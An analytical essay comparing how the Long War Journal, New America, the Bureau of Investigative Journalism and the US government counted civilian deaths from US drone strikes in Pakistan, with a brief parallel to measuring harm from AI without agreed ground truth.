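# Counting Civilian Deaths from Drone Strikes in Pakistan, and Measuring Harm from AI Without Agreed Ground Truth

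## The drone campaign in Pakistan and the four counts of its dead

Between 2004 and 2018 the United States carried out more than 400 drone strikes in Pakistan, most of them in the tribal districts along the Afghan border. The strikes killed between about 2,400 and 4,000 people, and the number of civilians among them is still disputed. Three private groups kept running counts of strikes and deaths, compiled from reports: the Long War Journal and New America, both in Washington, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (the Bureau) in London. The US government published a fourth count. The private groups' totals for civilian deaths range from 158 to 969, and nobody has a list of the dead that would show which is closest. People measuring harm from artificial intelligence are often in a similar position, with several defensible counts and nothing to check them against.

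### The strikes

*One Decade of Drone Strikes in Pakistan* (Zenko, 2014) dates the start of the campaign to 17 June 2004, when a Hellfire missile killed the Taliban commander Nek Mohammed. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) carried out every strike until May 2016, when US special forces carried out one, according to *Pakistan*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's timeline of the last reported strikes. The targets were al-Qaeda, the Afghan Taliban and the Pakistani Taliban, a separate movement fighting to overthrow Pakistan's government.

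Most of the strikes took place under Barack Obama. New America's *Quietly, Pakistan Wages a Deadly Drone Campaign Inside Its Own Borders* (2025) counts 48 strikes under George W. Bush, 353 under Obama and 13 under Donald Trump. Strikes peaked at 122 in 2010. New America's *The Drones in Pakistan Are Silent* (2018) attributes the later decline to changes in the region. The United States had gone from about 100,000 soldiers in Afghanistan in 2010 to about 15,000 in 2018, so it had fewer troops to protect from fighters based across the border. Pakistan's army had also driven many militants out of the area, and much of what remained of al-Qaeda had moved to Syria and elsewhere in the Middle East.

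Even the date of the last strike differs between counts. In June 2018 New America gave it as 8 February of that year, when a missile killed the deputy commander of the Pakistani Taliban. The Bureau's researchers could not establish which side of the Afghan border that missile had hit, so they left the strike out of their data for both countries. The last strike they counted in Pakistan was on 24 January 2018 and killed between one and three people. Pakistan's foreign ministry said the strike had hit an Afghan refugee camp. The US embassy denied this, and the United Nations refugee agency said it had no camps in the tribal areas.

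### Why the campaign was secret

The CIA ran the strikes as covert action, the category in US law for operations in which the government does not intend to acknowledge its role. For years officials would neither confirm nor deny the strikes. Obama first acknowledged them in January 2012, in an online video chat, but the government still released very little about individual strikes. Zenko calls the covert status a fiction, which seems fair because newspapers around the world had covered the campaign for years. But the status still limited official information. Columbia Law School researchers attributed most of the uncertainty about civilian deaths to the US government's resistance to releasing information, which left news reports as the most common source for any figure.

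Pakistan's government also hid its own consent to the strikes. Pakistan's main intelligence service, the ISI, approved several of the earliest strikes in advance and watched the drones' video feed, according to a former US intelligence officer cited in Airwars' *The Bush Years*, an archived Bureau timeline. Publicly, the army claimed the 2004 attack on Nek Mohammed as its own, and until 2007 officials explained other strikes as army operations, car bombs or accidental explosions.

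The worst case was a strike in October 2006 on a religious school in Bajaur, one of the tribal districts. It killed more than 80 people, 69 of them children, and Pakistan's army said it was responsible. *Living Under Drones* (2012), a report by Stanford Law School and NYU School of Law, recounts what an aide to Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's president, later told a Pakistani newspaper. The aide said the government had thought it less damaging to claim the deaths than to reveal that it had let the United States bomb Pakistani soil. Official accounts from the early years could therefore be wrong about who fired the missile as well as about whom it killed.

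### Why so few people could reach a site

Most strikes hit North and South Waziristan, two of the seven districts that then made up the Federally Administered Tribal Areas. Pakistan's ordinary courts had no jurisdiction there, and acts of parliament applied only if the president ordered it. Pakistan merged the areas into a neighbouring province in 2018.

The Pakistani military kept nearly all outsiders out of the tribal areas, including journalists, most charities and Pakistanis from other parts of the country. A few foreign correspondents visited by army helicopter, under escort and for some hours at a time. Residents also had difficulty leaving, because curfews and checkpoints could turn a journey of a few hours into one of days. The Stanford and NYU researchers never entered the tribal areas. They interviewed 69 survivors, witnesses and relatives of the dead who had travelled to Pakistani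 cities. All but one were men, because custom and the dangers of the road kept women at home.

Local reporters could reach the sites, but at great risk. In December 2005 Hayatullah Khan photographed fragments of a Hellfire missile in the rubble of a house where two children had died. His photographs contradicted the official story of an accidental explosion. Unknown men abducted him within days, and six months later his body was found in government-issue handcuffs, with gunshot wounds. By 2012 the local journalists' union had counted at least ten colleagues killed since 2005, and its president said both the army and the Taliban forced reporters to file the stories each side wanted.

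Even people at the scene often could not count the dead reliably. The explosions often left bodies in pieces or burned beyond recognition, and after one strike a villager could not say whether four people had died or six. Many families in Waziristan live in large walled compounds, where women and small children keep apart from male visitors, and it is improper to ask a man about his female relatives. A neighbour might therefore not know how many people had been inside. These customs lower the counts, especially of women and children, whom reporters would have been most likely to call civilians.

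News of the strikes reached the outside world mainly through anonymous Pakistani officials and stringers, who are local part-time correspondents. Their accounts could be hard to reconcile. After a strike on 24 May 2012, the Associated Press reported ten dead militants, most of them Uzbek, in a hideout. Agence France-Presse reported five dead insurgents, and the BBC reported at least eight dead, of Turkmen origin, in a house. Within a day, other outlets reported that the missiles had struck a mosque during morning prayers, and some of their sources said that local villagers were among the dead. None of the informants was neutral. Pakistani and American officials had reason to describe the dead as militants, and the Taliban had reason to inflate the number of civilians.

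Pir Zubair Shah (2012) probably saw the campaign as closely as any reporter. He covered it for more than five years, counted bodies and graves, and sorted through missile fragments. The Taliban and the Pakistani military each held him prisoner at different times. He concluded that "even I can say very little for certain about what has happened."

American officials had drone video and intercepted calls, which no reporter had. Even so, researchers at CNA, a US defence research organisation, argued in 2014 that official estimates could plausibly be too low, because air crews find it hard to recognise civilian deaths when no troops are on the ground to check.

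### What the three private tallies counted

Because the strike sites were closed, the three groups counted reports of deaths. *A Meta-Study of Drone Strike Casualties* (Singh, 2013) notes that New America's staff collected media reports but did no fact-gathering of their own and did not try to verify them. The Long War Journal is a project of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank. In *Pakistan Strikes*, its editor, Roggio, describes its numbers as estimates based on press reporting from an area that the Taliban controlled and few journalists covered. The Bureau also used court papers, leaked documents and some field investigations of its own, though news stories supplied most of its material. It followed the strikes from 2010 until 2019, when the monitoring group Airwars took over the work and preserved the Bureau's pages in *The Covert Drone Wars Archive*.

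The final totals for Pakistan are these:

| Tally | Counts deaths from | Strikes | People killed | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long War Journal | 2006 | – | – | 158 |
| New America | 2004 | 414 | 2,366–3,702 | 245–303 |
| The Bureau | 2004 | 430 | 2,515–4,026 | 424–969 |

The figures for New America and the Bureau come from *Crystal Clear* (Giacomello and Martinelli, 2021), which compares the two databases. The Bureau's figures match those in Airwars' *Strikes in Pakistan*. The table gives only civilian deaths for the Long War Journal. That figure comes from an encyclopaedia entry, *American drone strikes in Pakistan*, and is consistent with the 153 civilian deaths that Singh found on the Journal's own site in July 2013. The Journal also listed 2,526 dead as Taliban, al-Qaeda or their allies. The US government's figure cannot go in the table because it pools strikes in several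 countries and covers only 2009 to 2015.

The low end of each range is the sum of the lower figures recorded for each strike, and the high end is the sum of the higher ones. Unlike a pollster's margin of error, these ranges don't imply that the true number probably lies inside them. If every newspaper repeated the same wrong number from the same official, the range for that strike would be narrow but would miss the true number.

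New America's and the Bureau's counts of strikes differ by 16, or about 4 per cent. Their ranges for total deaths overlap from 2,515 to 3,702, which is most of the width of both. Their ranges for civilian deaths do not overlap, as New America's highest figure, 303, is 121 below the Bureau's lowest. The Long War Journal's total for civilian deaths is lower still, and is below the Bureau's minimum for children alone, 172.

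The Long War Journal's later starting date explains little of its lower count of civilian deaths. For the missing years, 2004 and 2005, New America lists five civilians killed, and the Bureau lists between seven and thirteen. Adding either figure would leave the Journal's total well under 200.

The yearly figures in Giacomello and Martinelli's paper help show where New America and the Bureau disagree. For 2006, when there were only two strikes, New America counts 87 to 99 civilian deaths and the Bureau 90 to 100. One of the two was the attack on the school in Bajaur, which drew unusually wide publicity. (Those two strikes account for about a third of New America's civilian total for the whole campaign.) For 2010, the year with the most strikes, New America counts at most 24 civilian deaths and the Bureau at least 89. So the disagreement builds up over many smaller strikes, in which a handful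 of people died and the press reported little about who they were.

That suggests the dispute is mostly about how to classify the dead, and much less about how many there were. New America also lists 211 to 328 dead whose status its staff could not determine. If all of them were civilians, its civilian total would be 456 to 631, which is within the Bureau's range. There is no evidence that they all were, but the choice of how to classify unidentified people could account for the gap between the two ranges.

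Giacomello and Martinelli take the close match on the number of strikes as a sign that both databases are reliable. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three groups drew on largely the same newspapers and wire services, so their counts were not fully independent. A strike that no reporter heard about would be missing from every tally, and the tallies would still agree. Zenko gives the example of a May 2007 strike that the CIA carried out at the ISI's request to support Pakistani troops. A journalist later revealed it, but the databases did not include it when Zenko wrote in 2014.

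### Ground truth

Ground truth is the correct answer against which researchers can check a measurement. For the drone strikes, it would be a list of everyone who died, with enough information about each person to tell whether they belonged to an armed group. The number of people who died in a particular house is a matter of fact, and an investigator with free access to the graves and the families might have come close to establishing it. Whether a dead man was a civilian is harder to establish, because the answer also depends on how the investigator defines "civilian". Two investigators could know everything about a villager who sold food to Taliban fighters and still disagree about whether he was one.

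People who measure harm from AI often lack ground truth for both of these reasons. When someone comes to harm after following a chatbot's advice, the conversation is stored on a private phone and a company's servers. The family and the doctor may never learn of it, so outsiders mostly count the cases that reach a newspaper or a court. The company has better records, but it has an interest in the result and usually cannot see what the person did after closing the chat. Even with a complete transcript, people could disagree about whether the advice caused the injury, or whether a given answer was harmful at all. Some measurements of AI have a firm check, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether proof-checking software accepts a proof. Nobody has built a check like that for most kinds of harm, and better records alone would not provide one where people disagree about what counts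 as harm.

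## The US government's count

The US government had access to information that no newspaper had, and its count of civilian deaths was the lowest of the four throughout the campaign. Officials gave the early figures anonymously because the strikes were secret. The government did not publish a total under its own name until July 2016.

### Official claims from 2009 to 2012

In December 2009 an unnamed official told the New York Times that about 80 missile attacks in under two years had killed more than 400 enemy fighters and "just over 20" civilians. ProPublica's *Stacking Up the Administration's Drone Claims* (2012), a collection of such statements, includes part of the official's reasoning, which was that drones could film a target for hours before and after a strike, and that the civilians who died had been beside major terrorists or at places terrorists used. Roggio's *Low civilian casualties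 in US air campaign in Pakistan* reports another argument from the same official: the Pakistani press rarely reported local protests over civilian deaths, whereas such protests were routine in Afghanistan when a bomb went astray. The lack of reports is weak evidence, because news of a protest in the closed tribal areas might never have reached the papers.

At that point New America estimated 250 civilian deaths since 2006, and the Long War Journal estimated 94. Roggio supported the campaign, but he too doubted the official figure. He wrote that more than 80 strikes were bound to have killed more than 20 civilians, because missiles sometimes hit compounds where fighters lived among families.

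In May 2010 officials told Reuters that strikes over the previous two years had killed more than 500 militants and fewer than 30 civilians. They said the civilians included some people who lived or travelled with wanted men, such as the second wife of the Pakistani Taliban's leader, who died with him in August 2009. So, at least in that case, the CIA did not count someone killed near a militant as a militant.

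The strongest claim came from John Brennan, Obama's chief counterterrorism adviser. On 29 June 2011 he said of US counterterrorism operations that for nearly a year "there hasn't been a single collateral death" (the death of a bystander). In August he said instead that the government "has not found credible evidence of collateral deaths" for more than a year. This second claim could be true even if many bystanders had died, as long as the government hadn't found out or hadn't believed the reports. Other officials kept to the original claim, saying that drones had killed more than 600 militants and no non-combatants since May 2010.

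Scott Shane of the New York Times described the evidence behind these claims in an article that August, which Truthout republished. Officials told him that drone crews watched a target for hours or days and used software to model the blast. Afterwards the crews watched people pull the dead and wounded from the rubble, and followed the funerals. Informants reported from the ground, and the CIA and the National Security Agency intercepted calls and emails about who had died. One official said it "defies logic" that the CIA would start missing civilian deaths just as its coverage was improving.

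That argument has some merit, and the officials were broadly right about the trend. The Bureau later recorded only three civilian deaths in Pakistan between the end of 2012 and July 2016. But Brennan's figure of zero was almost certainly wrong for the year he described. According to its account on DefenceTalk, the Bureau examined 116 reported strikes from 23 August 2010 to 29 June 2011. Working with the Pakistani reporter Rahimullah Yusufzai and researchers in the tribal areas, it identified 45 civilians killed in ten of those strikes. Many had died in March 2011 at Datta Khel, in North Waziristan. Airwars records that Pakistan's ambassador raised his government's concerns about that attack at the highest levels in Washington.

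Common Dreams' *New Questions over CIA Nominee Brennan's Denial of Civilian Drone Deaths* (2013) reports another version of Brennan's claim, in which he said that US intelligence had received "no information" about civilian deaths that year. This version is particularly hard to defend because a formal complaint from an ally is information, even if the CIA had good reason to disbelieve it.

People who admired the drones were sceptical too. Roggio called the claim of zero civilian deaths "absurd". Colonel David Sullivan, an air force pilot who had flown both drones and ordinary aircraft, told Shane that no air campaign had ever been 100 per cent successful. Accounts of a strike on 6 May 2011 differed widely. An American official said the missiles had hit a pickup truck and killed nine militants. The Bureau reported that they had hit a religious school, a restaurant and a house, killing 12 militants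 and six civilians, whom it named.

Officials also told Shane that the whole campaign since 2001 had killed more than 2,000 militants and about 50 non-combatants. The figure of 50 cannot include the children killed at the school in Bajaur, so the officials either left out that strike or counted most of the dead as militants. By May 2012 a senior official was putting civilian deaths in Pakistan under Obama in the "single digits", according to a New York Times passage quoted in emptywheel's *John Brennan Liar* (2012). The official said that outsiders who counted scores or hundreds of deaths had unwittingly relied on false propaganda.

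### The release of 1 July 2016

The government's first published count was three pages long. It appeared on a Friday afternoon before a holiday weekend, as the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities*. The Director of National Intelligence oversees the US intelligence agencies, and the figures came from the agencies that had carried out the strikes. They covered 20 January 2009, when Obama took office, to 31 December 2015, and every country except Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. The government counted:

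- 473 strikes
- 2,372 to 2,581 combatant deaths
- 64 to 116 non-combatant deaths

On these figures, 2 to 5 per cent of the dead were non-combatants, or roughly one non-combatant death for every four to seven strikes. The Office acknowledged that non-governmental organisations' estimates of non-combatant deaths for the same period ranged from more than 200 to slightly more than 900.

It defined non-combatants as people whom international law protects from attack. This definition excluded anyone who belonged to a party to the conflict, took a direct part in the fighting, or was "targetable in the exercise of U.S. national self-defense". The Office said its non-combatant range included deaths where analysts had too little evidence to call the person a combatant. If the agencies followed this practice, uncertainty would have raised the official non-combatant figure. A 2012 press report said instead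 that they presumed military-age men to be combatants.

There is a good case for taking the lower figure seriously. The government counted at least 2,436 people killed in total and the Bureau at least 2,753, a difference of about 12 per cent. They disagreed more about who the dead were, as the private tallies did among themselves, and the private groups had little information about that. The Office gave three reasons why its count might be better.

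Intelligence about membership in an armed group came first. Analysts could consider whether a man did work for the group similar to a soldier's, whether he gave or carried out its orders, and whether his actions showed "meaningful integration into the group". If a newspaper reports that a missile killed a shopkeeper, but the CIA has a recording of him passing orders to fighters, the tallies will list him as a civilian, and their compilers cannot correct the mistake without the recording. The government's definition may also explain part of the gap. The self-defence clause is broad, and the Office did not explain whom it covered or how many of the dead fell under it.

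The agencies also collected evidence before, during and after each strike, including video, informants' reports, intercepted communications, satellite imagery, accounts from local officials and the press reports that everyone else used. Before a strike, this evidence was meant to show how many people were present and whether they were engaged in terrorism. Afterwards, it often let analysts confirm how many had died and whether they were combatants. The agencies had far more evidence than any outside group, and it may have been very good for counting bodies. Identifying the dead was harder. Richard Armitage, a former deputy secretary of state, recalled reading official accounts of 12 or 15 insurgents killed and thinking that "they could be cooks". In January 2015, a strike killed two Western hostages because the CIA had not known they were in the building.

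Finally, the Office said that terrorist organisations and others deliberately spread false reports through the local media on which some outside estimates relied. This did happen, and the private trackers said so. But officials also had motives for misleading the same newspapers, and propaganda doesn't explain well what reporters found at the sites. The Associated Press sent reporters into the tribal areas and in February 2012 reported that ten strikes had killed 56 civilians and 138 militants. Villagers repeating Taliban propaganda would be very unlikely to have described most of the dead as militants. The civilian deaths reported from those ten strikes nearly equal the government's lower figure for all 473.

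The Office acknowledged "inherent limitations" on counting the dead in places that US personnel could not safely enter, and it promised to revise its figures if credible new information emerged. Savage and Shane (2016), in *U.S. Reveals Death Toll From Airstrikes Outside War Zones*, report that Roggio responded that "they're guessing, too", though perhaps with better information than he had.

### One total for seven years

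The main objection to the release is that nobody outside the government could check it. It gave one total for seven years and did not list the countries. A senior official confirmed to Savage and Shane that Pakistan was among them, but the release did not show how many of the 64 to 116 had died there. Jameel Jaffer of the American Civil Liberties Union argued that the government should publish the date and place of every strike, the number of people killed, and whether they were civilians or combatants. Without dates and places, an outsider could not compare an official finding with a villager's account or a list of names.

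The Bureau replied in an article that Truthout published as *Obama Drone Casualty Numbers a Fraction of Those Recorded by the Bureau*. It had recorded 380 to 801 civilian deaths for the same countries and years. Its lowest figure was more than three times the government's highest, so the two ranges did not overlap.

Because the government released a single total, readers could not tell what it had concluded about individual strikes. In December 2009 a US strike in Yemen hit a camp of poor families and killed 41 civilians, half of them children, according to the journalist Jeremy Scahill. If the government accepted that number, its total left only 23 to 75 non-combatant deaths for the other 472 strikes, including every strike in Pakistan. If it rejected the number, it was disputing an unusually well-investigated case, because a delegation of Yemeni members of parliament had visited the site.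 Savage and Shane noted that this strike and the one at Datta Khel would together seem to exceed the government's lower figure.

No one could tell whether the government still stood by Brennan's claim, either. Yearly totals would have shown whether it did, and the government could have published them without naming a country or a target.

In 2010 the CIA had told the American Civil Liberties Union that even the existence of records on drone strikes was classified, because confirming it would reveal intelligence sources and methods. That explains why officials published no list of strikes, but it gives outsiders no further reason to believe the total.

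The Long War Journal's *US government releases data on 'counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities'* was more sympathetic to the government. The Journal had counted 207 civilian deaths in Pakistan and Yemen over the same years, 100 of them in Pakistan. It considered both the government's estimate and the higher outside estimates possible, but agreed that nobody could resolve the difference without examining each strike individually. So even the tracker closest to the government's position could not use the release to correct its own count.

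### The end of the annual figures

On the day of the release, Obama ordered the government to publish such figures every year and to address the general reasons for any differences from outside counts. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence published its *Summary of 2016 Information Regarding United States Counterterrorism Strikes* in January 2017. It listed 53 strikes, 431 to 441 combatant deaths and one non-combatant death. This time the Office said it had found no discrepancies with "credible reporting" from non-governmental organisations. The government decided which reports were credible, and again it gave no details of individual strikes.

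The government made no third release under the order. Donald Trump's administration ignored the May 2018 deadline, as Fortune (2019) reported, and in March 2019 Trump revoked the requirement in the White House's *Executive Order 13862* (2019). He left the rest of Obama's order in force, including its instructions on protecting civilians and investigating their deaths.

The White House justified the change by pointing to reporting duties that Congress had since created. The main one, Section 1057 of a 2017 defence law, requires the Pentagon to report each year on civilian casualties from US military operations. Human Rights First objected in *President Trump Revokes Reporting Requirement on Lethal Strikes* that the revoked provision had covered every part of the government. Section 1057 does not cover the CIA, so a report under it would have left out nearly the whole campaign in Pakistan.

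Congress later required a separate annual report on strikes outside areas of active hostilities, including the number of combatant and non-combatant deaths. The requirement ran only to 2022, and the government did not have to publish the report. Crow (2023), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 118–10*, proposed extending the requirement to 2027 and making the unclassified version of the report public.

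### What the Pentagon publishes now

The Pentagon's reports under Section 1057 do give details of individual strikes. In its report for 2024, it acknowledged two civilians killed and two injured. For 2025, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) acknowledges 153 killed and 243 injured in its *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026). All were casualties of three air strikes in Yemen in April 2025, and the report gives the date, place and toll of each.

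With that much detail, readers can catch mistakes they could not have found in the 2016 release. For the strike near Saada, the report's table lists 68 people killed and 47 injured, but the text below it reverses the numbers. The table must be right, because the deaths add up to 153 only if 68 people were killed.

Outsiders can also get a finding changed. US Africa Command had acknowledged that a strike near El Burr, Somalia, in April 2018 killed a woman and a child. After civil society groups sent more information, the command re-examined the footage with new methods and interviewed more people. In 2025 it concluded that the strike had also killed a teenage boy, whose death it had missed in earlier reviews even though the military had video of the strike.

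The Pentagon counts a case when it judges it "more likely than not" that a US operation harmed civilians. Like the intelligence agencies in 2016, it attributes its differences from outside groups to planning records and intelligence that those groups lack. The Yemen Data Project, an independent monitor, counted at least 238 civilians killed in the 2025 Yemen campaign, according to The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026). That gap may narrow, because the military was still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen when it compiled its report.

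More detail has not settled who counts as a civilian. The Pentagon found no civilian casualties in its 2025 attacks on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, which killed more than 120 people. The administration calls the dead "narco-terrorists", while Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) calls the attacks extrajudicial executions.

The military also has far fewer people to do this work now. Its centre for civilian protection shrank from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. An official told The Intercept that the team at Central Command, which covers Yemen and Iran, had gone from ten people to one. The figures for 2026, which will have to cover the war with Iran, are not due until 2027. In May 2026 the head of Central Command told senators that his forces had used 13,629 munitions in that war and that there was one active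 investigation into civilian casualties.

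## The Long War Journal and New America: counting what the press agrees on

New America and the Long War Journal counted deaths from published news reports, so outsiders could check much more of their work than of the government's. New America's researchers were trying to find out what share of the dead were civilians, and they wrote rules for working it out. Bill Roggio, the Long War Journal's editor, mainly wanted to know which armed groups the United States was attacking, and his civilian count was a by-product. Journalists and analysts quoted both counts as civilian death rates, but neither measures that rate well.

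### New America's rules

In early 2010, claims about the share of civilians among the dead ranged from almost none to almost all. New America's paper *An Analysis of U.S. Drone Strikes in Pakistan, 2004-2010* cites Pakistani statistics of more than 700 civilian deaths in 2009 alone, one estimate that civilians were 98 per cent of the dead, and another that they were 10 per cent. The paper gives moral and legal reasons for wanting to know the "real civilian death rate", and also the political reason that Pakistanis might object less to the strikes if the rate was low.

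Peter Bergen, a journalist and CNN analyst, directed the work. *Drone Wars* (Bergen, 2013), his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, lists the 16 outlets his researchers used. They were three wire services (the Associated Press, Reuters and Agence France-Presse), four American newspapers, two British ones, five Pakistani outlets, the BBC and CNN. The list changed a little over time, and the version Singh quoted that summer included Al Jazeera. A fixed list stops researchers from searching for whichever report suits them, but this one left out local reporting in Urdu and other languages, which might have been better informed about a particular village.

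A strike enters the database only if two credible outlets report it. Giacomello and Martinelli add that New America treats several attacks as one strike only when they took place in the same area within two hours. The researchers then sort the dead according to the words the reporters used:

| What the reports contain | How New America enters the dead |
|---|---|
| Two or more say "militants", and the others use a neutral word such as "people" | Militants |
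| Two or more say "civilians", "women" or "children" | Civilians |
| One says "civilians", "women" or "children", but most do not | Unknown |
| The reports contradict each other too much for the researchers to choose | Unknown |
| One says that "some" of the dead were civilians, and no outlet gives a number | One third of the dead in that report go down as civilians or unknown |

"Suspected militants" count as militants. So do "foreigners", unless a report also calls them civilians. The word "tribesmen" is neutral. Counting foreigners as militants is a fair guess for Waziristan, where many of them were Arab or Uzbek fighters, but some fighters had families with them, whom this rule could count as militants too.

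The one-third rule is the oddest. Suppose a wire service reports that a missile killed nine people, "some" of them women and children, and no other outlet gives a figure. New America enters three of the nine as civilians or unknown. There is no reason to think a third is right for any given strike, but a researcher has to enter something, and zero would contradict the only report. A fixed fraction at least prevents the researcher from picking a high number for one strike and a low one for the next.

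New America gives each figure as a range, from the lowest number in the reports to the highest. In the final data for Pakistan, the low figures are 1,910 militants, 245 civilians and 211 unknown, which add up to the low total of 2,366 deaths. The high figures are 3,071, 303 and 328, which add up to the high total of 3,702.

New America's "unknown" column lets it record conflicting reports without counting anyone twice. Suppose five men die, and some outlets call them militants while others call them civilians. With only two columns, a researcher who wanted to respect both accounts would have to enter a range of zero to five in each, and the high figures would add up to ten deaths. New America instead enters five unknown, which keeps the total at five, but the reports that the men were civilians then do not affect the civilian total.

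Readers can also catch mistakes when a table's parts should add up to its total. In the table that Bergen gave the Senate, the low figures for the three groups add up to 2,049, but the printed total is 2,003. One of the mistakes is in the militant column, where the yearly figures add up to 1,541 but the printed total is 1,588.

### The case for fixed rules

Singh called the method predictable, replicable and consistent. Those are virtues in a dispute where most of the other numbers came from anonymous officials or from the Taliban. The same steps apply to a strike in 2006 and a strike in 2012. New America also published its sources for each strike, so a critic could check the articles and dispute a particular entry.

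Charli Carpenter, a political scientist, did this in a post on the blog Duck of Minerva. She praised the data as transparent, then picked out an entry she thought was wrong and suggested recoding the whole set under a different rule for doubtful cases.

The rules also give some protection against false claims. If one newspaper prints a Taliban spokesman's story that 30 villagers died, and the other outlets report six dead militants, the civilian total doesn't change. According to Bergen, the newspaper Dawn reported in 2010 that Pakistani authorities estimated 140 civilian deaths for every militant killed in 2009. New America's figure for that year was 66 to 80 civilians and at least 241 militants. A claim like Dawn's can't enter the database, because researchers build it strike by strike from at least two reports.

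This protection is limited, though. One outlet's inflated death toll can still raise the top of the range for total deaths, and one report of "some" civilians can still add to the civilian or unknown column through the one-third rule.

The larger problem is that two outlets often rely on the same source. Stanford Law School and NYU School of Law cite several stories from the summer of 2012 that Dawn and the Express Tribune had reprinted from Agence France-Presse. All three outlets are on New America's list, so one official's statement to one wire reporter could enter the database through all of them. *Counting Drone Strike Deaths*, by Columbia Law School researchers Grut and Shah (2012), reports that the Stanford and NYU team checked the articles New America used for the first seven months of 2012. In 74 per cent of them, anonymous government officials were the only source for the number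 of militants killed.

Grut and Shah objected to the two-outlet rule because officials talk to all the wire services, while a dead man's brother may talk to only one local reporter. The rule therefore excludes false reports of civilian deaths much more effectively than false reports of militant deaths, but it also excludes true reports of civilian deaths. The Pakistani newspaper The News reported that a strike on 22 August 2011 had killed an Arab family. Grut and Shah found no other outlet that reported this. They thought it sensible to leave such strikes out of a count, but accepted that the family may well have died.

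### What New America's figures are good for

Because its errors are mostly undercounts, New America's civilian total is best treated as a cautious minimum. It isn't a strict minimum, since two outlets can repeat the same false claim of civilian deaths, but that was probably less common than missing real ones.

A figure from Pakistan's government supports this reading. In 2013 the government told Ben Emmerson, a United Nations investigator, that drones had killed at least 400 civilians and that another 200 of the dead were probably non-combatants. Bergen told the senators that the figure of 400 fitted New America's data, which then showed 258 to 307 civilians and 196 to 330 unknown. It fits only if at least 93 of the unknown were civilians. If the other 200 were civilians too, nearly all of the unknown would have to be. Pakistan's government was not a neutral source, but it had better access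 to the area than any newspaper.

The data can also be used, with some care, to track trends. Carpenter pointed out that New America measures *reported* civilian deaths, so a fall in its figures could mean that fewer civilians were dying or that reporters had become more willing to call the dead "militants". The fall was probably real. Pakistani security officials told the Washington Post in mid-2010 that civilian deaths had dropped significantly, crediting better technology and more informants. For 2012, New America counted five civilian deaths, the Long War Journal four, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism seven to 42. Even the top of the Bureau's range was far below its figures for 2009 to 2011.

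New America's most informative findings may be about the targets. By April 2013 it had recorded the deaths of 55 militant leaders in Pakistan, about 2 per cent of everyone killed, each reported by at least two credible sources. About a third of the strikes under George W. Bush killed a leader, compared with fewer than 13 per cent under Barack Obama. Obama had told CNN in September 2012 that the government used drones only against people it could not capture before they moved forward with a plot against the United States. Bergen argued that this could not be right, because most of the dead were low-ranking fighters who could not effectively plot against the country.

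The two-outlet rule does little to weaken findings of this kind, because many outlets report the death of a famous commander. Some of those reports were still wrong. New America's 2010 paper lists three men, including a son of Osama bin Laden, who resurfaced after reporters had declared them dead in 2009.

### The Long War Journal's method

Roggio told Grut and Shah in July 2012 that civilian deaths were not the Journal's main focus. He was tracking "who they're targeting, where they're targeting, whose areas are being targeted", and which Taliban commander controlled each area. He or a colleague wrote an article about each strike, usually from one or two press reports, and updated a set of charts. He relied on English-language reports, which he said hindered his work.

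The Journal published very little about how it counted. Long War Journal's *US air campaign in Pakistan heats up* (2010) explains in one sentence that the civilian total is the sum of the civilian deaths the media reported in each attack. Singh looked for a fuller explanation, including how Roggio handled conflicting reports, and could not find one.

Roggio told Grut and Shah that he used the figure he believed was most reliable. For one strike, the Chinese agency Xinhua reported 11 dead militants and Agence France-Presse reported 12. He used 12 because Agence France-Presse published its report a little later and he trusted that agency more.

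This approach has some merit. Roggio had read these reports almost daily for years and knew the armed groups, their commanders and their territory. A rule that gives every outlet on a list the same weight makes no use of that knowledge. If a report describes a strike on a compound of the Haqqani network, an Afghan Taliban faction, in a valley the network doesn't control, someone like Roggio might notice the discrepancy, while a researcher counting labels would not. Later figures also tend to be better than early ones, because people keep finding bodies in the rubble.

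The disadvantage is that nobody else can repeat Roggio's judgement or see how unsure he was. Grut and Shah added up the civilian deaths in the Journal's articles for 2011 and got 3 to 38, while the Journal's chart showed 30. Most of the spread came from the attack at Datta Khel on 17 March. The Journal's article on that attack gave 14 to 35 dead and noted that accounts differed on whether they were militants or civilians, but the chart's single number didn't show this uncertainty.

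The Journal also sorted the dead into only two groups, civilians and "Taliban/Al Qaeda", even though it had complained in a 2010 article that Pakistani reports often gave only a number of "people" killed. Roggio counted as civilians only those whom a report called civilians, so without a third group, unidentified people would have ended up among the militants.

The 2010 article calls the Journal's civilian figure "undoubtedly a low estimate". Roggio's charts gave a single figure, but he offered no firm number when he rejected the CIA's claim of zero civilian deaths. Civilians, he said, "could be 20 percent. They could be 5 percent." His remarks are reproduced in *C.I.A. Is Disputed on Civilian Toll in Drone Strikes* (2011), on the website of FDD, the think tank that runs the Journal.

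The Journal's work served its main purpose very well. Grut and Shah, who strongly criticised its civilian count, called its tracking of the reported deaths of militant leaders exceptional. Its 2010 article breaks down the first 101 strikes by the commander whose territory they hit. The Haqqani network's areas took 25, Mullah Nazir's 20 and Hafiz Gul Bahadar's six. Roggio notes that Pakistan's government regarded all three as "good Taliban" because they did not attack the Pakistani state. So about half of the strikes hit the territory of groups that Pakistan was willing to tolerate. This pattern, which neither New America's columns nor the Bureau's would have shown, helps explain why the American and Pakistani governments quarrelled over the campaign.

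Even this breakdown is limited because it is based on who controlled the land. A strike in Nazir's territory may have killed a farmer or al-Qaeda members staying there.

### How the counts became death rates

The Journal itself published a civilian death rate in a 2010 article, which divides 94 civilian deaths by 985 total deaths and reports that "only 9.5 percent of the casualties reported have been identified as civilians". That wording is careful and correct, but the article then says that such a small percentage suggests the strikes had become more accurate, which doesn't follow. If reporters could not identify most of the dead, the percentage would have been small however accurate the strikes were.

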